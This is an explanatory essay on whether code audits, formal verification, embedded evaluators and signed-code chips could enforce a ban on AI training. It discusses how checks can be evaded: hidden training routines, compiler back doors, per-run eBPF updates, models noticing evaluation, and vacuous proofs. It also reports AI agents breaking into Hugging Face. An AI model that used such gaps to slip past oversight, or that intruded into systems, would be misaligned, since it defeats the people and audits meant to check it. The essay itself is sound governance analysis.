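### What about programs that change themselves?

A ban on self-modifying programs wouldn't exclude most AI products, because they don't learn while people are using them. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. Its examples include complex classifiers, and the AI devices that the agency had cleared by then were typically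 locked. The ban would also allow a language model with fixed weights, since it doesn't change with use either.

Training an AI model does not require a program to change its own code. The training program's instructions stay the same throughout the run while it reads data and writes a file of weights, much as a word processor writes a document. A developer can then load the new file into a product by hand, so a company could release a better model every week this way. A literal ban on code that changes as it runs would also prohibit web browsers, which turn the scripts on a page into new machine instructions while the user reads the page.

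To cover training, the law would have to treat stored data as part of the program whenever the data affects what the program does next. But the airline server would then count as changing itself each time it sells a seat, because the sale changes the answer it gives the next customer. The key generator would also count, because it overwrites its internal state after every draw. The bridge simulation updates a running total, and lawmakers would need a reason to treat that total differently from a model weight.

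## Can a code audit show whether a program is AI?

To enforce a ban on training, or on programs with learned parameters, an inspector has to work out whether a particular program violates it. The obvious way is to read the code or have another program read it. A theorem from the 1950s rules out an automatic checker that gets every case right, but it rules out less than people sometimes think. Auditors also face more practical problems, such as source code that doesn't match the program that runs.

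### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. To decide a property, a checker must finish and give the right yes-or-no answer for every program.

Rice's result builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program will stop or run forever. A programmer could then write a program that applies the checker to its own code, runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

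Now suppose the law bans any program that outputs parameters fitted to its input data, and someone offers the regulator a checker that recognises all such programs. Take any program P that needs no input, and build a new program Q that does two things:

1. It runs P and throws away P's output.
2. It runs a known training routine on the input data and outputs the fitted parameters.

If P stops, Q goes on to train a model, so it has the banned property. If P runs forever, Q never reaches the training routine and outputs nothing, so it lacks the property. The regulator could therefore find out whether P stops by running the checker on Q. Turing proved that this can't be done for every P, so the checker can't exist.

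For example, P might check each even number from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and nobody has proved him right or wrong. Q trains a model only if he was wrong, so an inspector who could classify Q would have settled the conjecture.

### What the theorem leaves open

A regulator could safely ignore that version of Q. Mathematicians have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so Q would run for a very long time before it trained anything. The theorem concerns a single method that works for all programs, including ones designed to be baffling. It doesn't stop an engineer from reading an ordinary training program and recognising it as one.

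Real computers also have finite memory, whereas Turing's imaginary machine has unlimited memory. If nothing outside interferes, a program on a real machine must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, a checker could run the program until one of these happened. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this is no help in practice.

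The question is more useful with a time limit, because a regulator mostly wants to know whether a program will train a model within, say, a year in a particular data centre. Running the program for a year would answer that, but by then the company would have its model, and the program might have behaved differently with other data.

The most important gap in Rice's theorem is that it allows a checker that approves only programs it can show to be harmless and rejects everything else. Such a checker can avoid ever approving a harmful program, but the theorem guarantees that it will reject some harmless ones. Programmers who want approval can reduce the number of these mistakes by writing simpler code. This approach would be hopeless for sorting through all existing software, but it could work for new programs whose developers have to apply for permission.

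### Can anyone check a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the same kind of argument to reach a much broader conclusion. They imagine a machine that can simulate any other program and takes the state of the world as its input. To contain it, a control program would have to block the machine whenever it would harm people and otherwise let it act. They then construct a program that runs an arbitrary program P and then harms people. A perfect harm checker would reveal whether P stops, which no program can determine for every P, so they conclude that containment is impossible in principle. Citing Rice's theorem, they add that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

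Little in the proof is specific to superintelligence. If "harms people" is replaced with "deletes a file", the same proof shows that no checker can identify every program that deletes files. Programmers can still often be quite sure that a program they write doesn't delete files, because they choose which program to build and don't have to predict what an arbitrary one will do. The group's definition of containment also requires the control program to allow every harmless action, so the theorem doesn't cover a control program that blocks anything doubtful, or one that prevents all harm by blocking everything.

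Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence worth having would need to be unrestricted, since people would want it to deal with problems like epidemics and climate change. That may be true, but the theorem isn't about usefulness. A government that wants to prevent superintelligence would probably accept restricted programs even if they were less useful.

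Their best practical illustration is the busy beaver, a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. Among programs with five internal states, the record holder since 1989 runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping. When the group wrote, about 40 others were still unclassified. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases and showed that the record could not be beaten. People were able to understand these programs, but it took 35 years, even though each program fits on an index card.

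### A checker that already works this way

Millions of computers use a checker that rejects any program it can't analyze. The checker, called the verifier, is part of eBPF, a Linux feature that lets users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. The kernel has full control of the machine, so a faulty program there could crash the machine or leak its secrets. The verifier therefore examines each program before the kernel loads it.

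The verifier reads bytecode, a compact form of instructions partway between source code and a binary. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), it first checks the map of possible routes through the program, then follows those routes without using actual data. *BRF* (2023) explains that the verifier tracks the type and possible range of each value as it goes.

Suppose a program reads a byte from the network, which can be anything from 0 to 255, and uses it to pick an entry from a table of 100 entries. The verifier would reject the program because the byte might point past the end of the table. The programmer can fix this by adding a test that stops the program unless the byte is below 100. After the test, the byte can only be from 0 to 99, so the verifier can accept the program without predicting which bytes will arrive.

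The checker also rejects some safe programs, partly because, according to *Keel* (2026), it tracks the range of each value but not how values relate to one another. Suppose one value lies between 0 and 255 and another is always 255 minus the first. Their sum is always 255, but a checker that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for anything up to 510. One remedy is to let programs come with a proof of safety that the kernel can check. *Keel* reports 13 previously unknown bugs in a checker of such proofs, including some that could let unsafe programs through.

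The eBPF verifier wouldn't keep AI out. It checks properties such as termination and memory safety (*Yaksha-Prashna*, 2026), and a neural network can satisfy both. A small network with 20 inputs, a middle layer of 16 values and two outputs does 20 × 16 + 16 × 2 = 352 multiplications and then stops. eBPF doesn't support fractions, but programmers can round the weights to whole numbers. Researchers have published small neural networks that run as eBPF programs and flag suspicious network traffic. The weights can be stored in a data table that the user can change after the verifier has approved the program.

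Even a program that trains a model can pass the check. The update in the opening example, which moved a single weight from 2 to 2.18, takes only a few multiplications and additions. The kernel runs an eBPF program each time some event occurs, such as the arrival of a packet, so a program could make one small update per run, terminate, and still train a model over many runs.

Nobody would train a large language model in eBPF, because eBPF programs run on ordinary processors and the verifier limits their complexity. But a language designed to exclude AI would also allow training unless it prohibited something that training needs. Training needs little more than multiplication, addition and a way to store numbers between steps, and it is hard to do much ordinary computing without those.

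### Searching for suspicious text

An easier method is to search source code for signs of AI, such as the names of popular machine learning libraries. This would find most AI programs today, because their developers have no reason to hide them. It would be useful for surveying honest companies.

It would work poorly against anyone else. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a program that trains GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in about 1,000 lines of plain C without a machine learning library. The variable names make its purpose obvious, but few of them remain in the binary, which is mostly loops that multiply and add numbers.

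Searching for those loops instead produces false alarms, because weather forecasting programs contain them too. To tell these programs from AI, an inspector generally has to look at the data or ask the people who use the program.

### Is the inspector reading the right program?

Everything so far assumes that the code an inspector reads is the code that runs. In 2024, someone planted a back door in xz, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, after spending years gaining the trust of its developers. Part of the malicious code was in the packages that people downloaded but missing from the public repository where reviewers would normally look. The rest was disguised as test data. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it after noticing that logins on his machine were taking half a second longer than they should have.

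In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how someone could alter a compiler so that it inserted a back door whenever it compiled the login program. The altered compiler could also recognise when it was compiling a new version of itself and insert the same alteration there. The attacker could then delete every trace from the source code, and the alteration would survive in the binaries. An inspector could read all the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong.

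The usual reply is reproducible builds, in which several people independently compile the same source code and check that their binaries are identical, bit for bit. This requires some preparation because compilers often put details such as the date or a folder name into the binary, which can make the binaries differ. Reproducible builds would expose a company that showed the inspector one program and compiled another.

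It wouldn't expose Thompson's trick if everyone used the same corrupted compiler. David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a test for that. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final binary matches the suspect one, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless somebody has corrupted both compilers in the same way.

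These methods would be hard to apply to AI systems. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, doesn't publish the source code of some of its main mathematical libraries, so an outsider couldn't rebuild everything that a training run uses. Even a perfect match shows only that a binary came from certain source code. The inspector would still need attestation or other evidence from the machines to find out which binary the data centre ran.

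Obfuscation could also, in theory, limit what inspectors learn from reading code. Cryptographers have designed a form of it that would rewrite a program so that nobody could tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was the original. The known methods are much too slow for anything like training a model, so inspectors don't need to worry about them yet.

### What auditors can learn from people and records

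Auditors inside a company can examine much more than code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes between kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. White-box access adds the system's inner workings, such as its weights. Outside-the-box access covers how the developer built and uses the system, including code, documentation, data and internal test results.

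*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it produces evidence about the actual system, while documents might describe a different one. The paper goes too far in assuming that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being evaluated as one reason that testing a finished model isn't enough. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also points out that some of the worst risks may arise inside the company developing the model, long before release.

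For a ban on training, the most valuable evidence is probably outside the code. A large training run leaves job schedules, budget requests, experiment logs and messages between engineers. An auditor can compare these records and ask people to explain anything that doesn't fit. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an auditor from asking an engineer what a program is for. The engineer might lie, but to go undetected, the lie would have to match all the records and the accounts of everyone else who worked on the project.

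### The embedded evaluators

That kind of audit depends on broad access, which AI companies have only begun to grant. In September 2026 Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

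Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto METR's reports, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. The exception for architecture could matter a lot to someone enforcing a ban on new kinds of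 model, though it may not matter much to someone studying how a model behaves.

OpenAI's terms, announced in November, are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI chose four evaluators and offered them resources including source code, training data and discussions with researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

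If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it clearly falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

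The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters reporting, says AI companies fear that evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals. Even if everyone behaves well, the two sides' interests conflict, because the information a company most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

All these evaluators check whether models and safeguards work properly, and they take it for granted that the company is training models. Auditors checking a pause would have to find out whether it is, so they would need breadth more than depth. METR could learn everything about the one large training run that OpenAI has agreed to let it study and still know nothing about another run elsewhere in the company. Short visits would also be a problem, because a company could start training the week after the auditors left. *Embedded Assessments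 for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter.

### What Illinois will require

A company can stop inviting outside evaluators, so a law requiring audits would put them in a stronger position. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers. It covers frontier-model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). Annual audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

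Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the auditor's task as checking compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework, a company's published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. An auditor might need to look at some code to see whether the company follows its plan, but the law doesn't require anyone to decide whether a program is AI or whether a training run should happen. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the law covers. That might be enough to make companies keep their paperwork in order, but it wouldn't deter a company from a training run worth billions.

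### Too much code to read

Broad access also gives auditors too much code to read, and AI makes this worse because models can write code much faster than people can review it. If a company's AI agents write a million lines of code a week and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, the auditors would need 83 people reading full-time to keep up.

Auditors have already faced a similar problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. They had two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the analysis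 agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

AI reviewers may well improve, but auditors would then have to trust them. Auditors who used a model made by the company they were auditing would be in much the same position as the programmers in Thompson's lecture, who relied on a compiler that somebody else had altered.

Auditors could instead read a random sample of the code. This would help them estimate how many files contain ordinary mistakes, but they would probably miss code that somebody has deliberately hidden. If one file in 10,000 contains a secret training routine and the auditors read 100 files at random, they have a 1% chance of finding it. They would do better to start with the company's largest computing jobs and trace each one back to the code it ran, because the months of computation that a large model needs are much harder to hide than a short training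 program among thousands of other files.

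## What can formal verification prove?

If a company has too much code for auditors to read, it could give them proofs about the code instead. Unlike a test, a proof can cover every possible input. Engineers have formally verified programs thousands of lines long, but for AI, the hard part is deciding what to prove.

### Specifications, models and proof checkers

Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list. Its specification has two parts: the result is in the list, and nothing in the list is greater than the result. To prove that the program meets this specification, an engineer also needs a model, which is a mathematical description of what each instruction does, including in cases such as a sum too big to store. The proof is a series of logical steps from the model and the code to the specification. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from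 the ones before.

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is routine, just as it is easier to check a completed sudoku than to solve it. A regulator therefore doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if it was a rival government or an AI model. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a method that works for every program, and programmers can choose to write programs that are easy to prove things about.

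The regulator has to trust the checker, the model and the specification. For example, suppose an engineer writes a specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list. If the engineer forgets to require that the result is in the list, a program that always returns the largest number the computer can store would pass.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known success is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Trustworthy Systems, an Australian research group, finished verifying in 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a readable form of the processor's instructions, and the group verified 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for every line of code it covered. The project took about 25 person-years, of which about 12 went into verifying the kernel and most of the rest into tools and methods. At 12 person-years per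 7,500 lines, verifying a million lines would take 1,600 person-years.

The team behind the seL4 kernel proved that its C code never departs from a specification of how the kernel should respond to every request. The proof, described in the paper *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were all correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reduced the need to trust the compiler by proving that the kernel's binary matches its C code. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access which data.

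A proof about software still assumes that the hardware behaves as modeled. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let one program read another's private data. A proof about a kernel's code couldn't have ruled these out if its model of the processor didn't include them.

Even so, the proof seems to have been worth the effort. seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports no violations of the verified properties since 2009. That is the project's own claim, but *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, notes that seL4 also withstood testers' attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. The seL4 project cites similar evidence about CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. Testers used about six years of processor time looking for errors in it, and as of early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they had tested without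 finding a case where it produced wrong code.

Verifying an operating system kernel such as seL4 would not prevent a computer from running AI. seL4 would run a training program as reliably as a spreadsheet program, because its specification covers tasks such as allocating memory to programs, regardless of how the programs use it.

### Proving things about a neural network

A proof about a neural network has to cover its weights as well as its code. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Suppose an image classifier gives each possible label a score, and the image x scores highest on label c. The network is locally robust at x, within a distance ε, if

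f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other label j and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

Here f_j is the score for label j, and xᵢ is one of the numbers in the input, such as a pixel's brightness.

Consider a tiny network with two inputs and two labels, A and B. It uses ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The score for A is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the score for B is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Take the input (0.5, 0.2) with ε = 0.1, so that x₁ can be anything in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ anything in [0.1, 0.3]. Nobody can test every point in that square, but a verifier can work out bounds for all of them at once:

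- x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so A's score lies in [0.1, 0.5].
- x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 0.6 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.1, so it is always negative and B's score is 0.

A's score minus B's is therefore at least 0.1, which proves that the network answers A everywhere in the square.

As in eBPF, interval bounds can be too loose because they ignore how values relate to one another. Suppose a further layer subtracts x₁ from A's score. The true result is −x₂, which is always negative. But the verifier subtracts a value in [0.4, 0.6] from one in [0.1, 0.5] as if the two were unrelated, which gives a range of [−0.5, 0.1]. One remedy is to divide the range of x₁ into four equal parts and compute the bounds for each separately. The upper bound then falls to −0.05 in every part, which proves that the result is always negative.

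Splitting quickly produces too many pieces to check. Halving the range of each of 100 inputs gives about 10³⁰ pieces. Better tools use tighter bounds and choose carefully where to split, but in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a fast method for verifying every network would also give a fast method for solving a huge class of puzzles, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, illustrate this connection with test problems that each encode a logic puzzle with up to 100 true-or-false variables as a small ReLU network. The network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. Like Rice's theorem, NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real networks are easier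 to verify.

### How large a network can researchers verify?

The best tool in the 2026 competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The largest network had 138 million weights. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same network as the largest in 2025. Leading AI companies don't usually publish the sizes of their models, but some open language models have about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as that network. A benchmark for transformers, the design behind most language models, used image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 weights.

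Even small networks can be hard to verify. For another benchmark, one of the organisers trained image classifiers in a way that makes verification easier. One classifier labelled 57% of ordinary test images correctly, but a leading verifier could prove for only 35% of the images that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

Eight of the 13 competing tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to support their positive answers with proofs that a separate checker could confirm.

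For a regulator, the limited coverage of these proofs may be a bigger problem than scale. Most of them cover small changes to one particular input, and it isn't obvious what counts as a small change to a sentence. One benchmark turns each sentence into 30 numbers and draws a box around several paraphrases. A proof that a filter treats everything in the box alike is useful, but it doesn't cover a harmful request whose numbers fall outside the box.

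### Chips that demand a proof

Computers could also run only programs that come with proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, credit this idea, called proof-carrying code, to a 1998 thesis by George Necula. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, and the programmer sends a program with a proof that it complies. The computer works out the conditions that exact program must meet, checks the proof and only then runs the program. Anyone who changes the program on the way has to supply a proof that fits the new version. With proof-carrying code, the programmer has to show that the program is acceptable, whereas the eBPF verifier has to establish this by analyzing the program itself.

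Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, want to build this check into hardware worldwide. GPUs, DNA synthesis machines and drones would not act without a proof that the action met a specification suited to the risk. Their main argument is that even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem. AI would help write the programs and their proofs. The two expect that powerful deployed systems would generally be ordinary code, because the workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. AI would extract what the networks had learned and rewrite it as code. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the scheme to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce it automatically.

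If chips run only programs that come with a proof, the effect on AI development depends on what must be proved. If the chips require only termination and memory safety, as eBPF does, a training program can comply. If they require a proof that a program can't contribute to a catastrophe, the rule would stop AI development, because nobody can currently supply that proof for a language model. It would also stop most other software that uses those chips, because hardly any of it comes with a proof.

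### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, sets out a more general version with three parts. The world model describes how the AI system's surroundings respond to its actions. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

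Suppose an AI system controls the power stations on a grid. The specification might be that the chance of a blackout in any year is below one in 10,000. Engineers can't forecast demand exactly, but the world model could allow it to be anything between 20 and 45 gigawatts and to change by up to 2 gigawatts a minute. If the guarantee holds for every pattern within those limits, the engineers don't need to know which one will occur. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of deliberate overestimate where feasible, and they don't require the model to describe the whole world.

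The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to specify harm. A blackout is easy to define, but manipulation isn't, and a language model that talks to the public can do harm in countless ways. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people should start with easier specifications that are already useful, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This is a good reason to do the research, although a computer that met that specification would still admit an intruder with a stolen password. It doesn't provide the specification that their hardware would need to prevent a catastrophe.

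Critics also doubt that world models can be reliable enough. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues that accurate predictions don't establish that a system is safe, because errors in its observations, memory or planning can spread into its decisions and persist when it updates.

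Supporters answer that a model can be wrong by a known amount. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes systems that learn models of their surroundings with a measurable error, which a verifier can take into account. Ammann suggests monitoring a system while it runs to detect when the world stops matching the model, and also describes designs with a simple backup controller. These answers are convincing for a power grid, where engineers know what to measure and which fallback is safe. They are much less convincing for a system that affects the world mainly by talking to people, since an error measured on past conversations may not apply to a more persuasive system.

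Even with a perfect specification, a proof about a chip's design holds only if nobody physically tampers with the chip, such as by cutting its wires or disturbing its power supply. Tegmark and Omohundro would make physical security part of the formal specification, but engineers can specify only the attacks they know about. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could change data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading nearby rows of a memory chip. Many proofs about software had relied on this being impossible.

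### What became of Britain's programme

The largest test of these ideas, a programme called Safeguarded AI, has changed course. ARIA, a British government research agency, has backed it with £59 million, and Dalrymple originally directed it. Its first aim, according to ARIA, was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

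In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. It moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available, and rapid progress had proved it false.

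Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. Its early results include a library of mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, which a team built after interviewing more than 80 people in the industry. Better-protected computers would be valuable, but they are a much smaller goal than a gatekeeper that checks every powerful AI system.

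### AI-written proofs

The change of plan makes sense partly because AI models have become much better at writing proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) asked models to write code from specifications and prove that the code met them. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Individual models did worse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best one, GPT-5, solved 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean.

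Those tasks were mostly small. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write and verify whole projects, using 43 multi-part projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent fully solved 27 projects, and ten were not solved by any agent. On the hardest projects, agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building a library of shared results, and a change to one part of the code often broke proofs elsewhere.

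AI can also write verification tools. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a verifier in two months, and it came second in the 2026 neural-network competition. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

High success rates can be misleading, though. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) recreated an earlier system that writes Dafny programs and ran it ten times on each of 164 short problems. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what their result should be, so the verifier had mostly checked basics such as whether they would finish. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separately defined specification. The researchers blame how people report such results more than the system, which used tests to check its answers.

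A program can meet its specification and still be wrong. In one of the group's examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification accepts any result of at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes. The group's system always ties its proofs to a specification, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on two benchmarks.

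### Do cheaper proofs help?

Making proofs easier to write helps most where people already know what to prove. If AI can do in an afternoon what took the seL4 team twelve person-years, companies could verify the software that protects their models' weights, and governments could verify the programs that inspectors install in data centres. A rule requiring proofs of simple properties would also burden ordinary programmers much less, because an AI model could write the proofs for them, but it could write them for AI developers too.

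Attempting a proof can also reveal faults in a specification. When Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, the agents exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But a consistent specification can still permit something terrible, and a proof can reveal this only if someone has first written down what would be terrible. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine closely.

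### Can "does not develop AI" be a specification?

A regulator might ask for a proof that a program never fits parameters to data. Such a proof needs a mathematical definition of "fits". The usual definition, choosing numbers that make some measure of error as small as possible, covers every program, including one that calculates payslips from staff records. If a program turns the data D into the numbers w(D), those numbers minimise ‖w − w(D)‖², the squared distance from the program's own output.

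The regulator could instead list error measures, such as the error in predicting the next word, but a developer could use one that wasn't on the list. The list would also cover harmless software, since spreadsheets fit a line by minimising squared error, the same measure used to train the one-weight model at the start.

A proof also has to hold for every input. The standard Python interpreter trains a model whenever someone gives it a training script, so nobody could prove that it never trains one. Banning the interpreter would ban most scientific computing along with AI. Definitions based on capability are no easier to verify, because nobody has a formula for "can do most office jobs" that a verifier could apply to a file of weights.

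Some narrower properties are easy to state, and engineers can prove them for suitably written programs.

| Property | What a proof would rule out | What the program could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stops within a fixed number of operations | A long training run in one go | Make one small update each time someone runs it |
| Never changes a certain file of weights | Retraining that model in place | Save new weights in another file |
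| Sends data only to listed machines | Sending weights directly to an unlisted machine | Train a model with the listed machines |
| Never writes weights to storage or the network | Keeping or sharing a newly trained model | Write code or training data for another model |

A regulator could combine several of these to confine a chatbot fairly tightly. The chatbot's server could be allowed to read its weights but not change or copy them, and to send out only text. That would make it much harder to secretly retrain the chatbot on the same server. However, the text could include code for a better model, which engineers could train on other machines. A proof about the program a company submits also doesn't stop the company from running a different one.

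## Could chips run only approved programs?

A chip that ran only approved programs would stop a company from showing a regulator one program and running another. The chip could check each program for a proof of compliance, as in proof-carrying code, but a list of approved programs is simpler. An authority examines each program and lists the acceptable ones, and the chip blocks everything else. The regulator then does not have to recognise AI, but the chip will also block a new weather model or an animator's rendering software until somebody approves it.

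### How a chip checks for approval

The authority usually approves a program by signing it digitally. It computes the program's fingerprint with a hash function and combines the fingerprint with a secret number, the private key. Chips check the signature with a public key, which anyone may know.

In a toy version, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 33. Suppose the program's fingerprint is 4. The authority computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The chip computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. That matches the fingerprint, so the chip runs the program. If someone alters the program and its fingerprint becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits so nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

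A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved this exact file, but not that they read it or that the program is harmless. The verifier therefore has to trust the authority's judgement and its ability to keep the key secret. In 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia's network and leaked two of its signing certificates, which others soon used to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows would still load drivers signed with them.

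A signature only helps if the machine checks it, and secure boot makes the check hard to skip. When the chip powers on, it runs a short program that the manufacturer stored permanently inside it. That program checks the signature on the next program before starting it, and each program does the same for the one after it until the operating system is running. This establishes that the machine started with approved software, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and every program in the chain, because a single faulty one could allow any software to run.

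iPhones already work this way, normally running only apps that Apple has signed. Apple says it reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024. However, the phone's web browser runs scripts from any page the user visits, without Apple's approval. AI software has a similar gap because the standard tools load weights and training scripts as data. To control AI, the authority would have to sign those as well.

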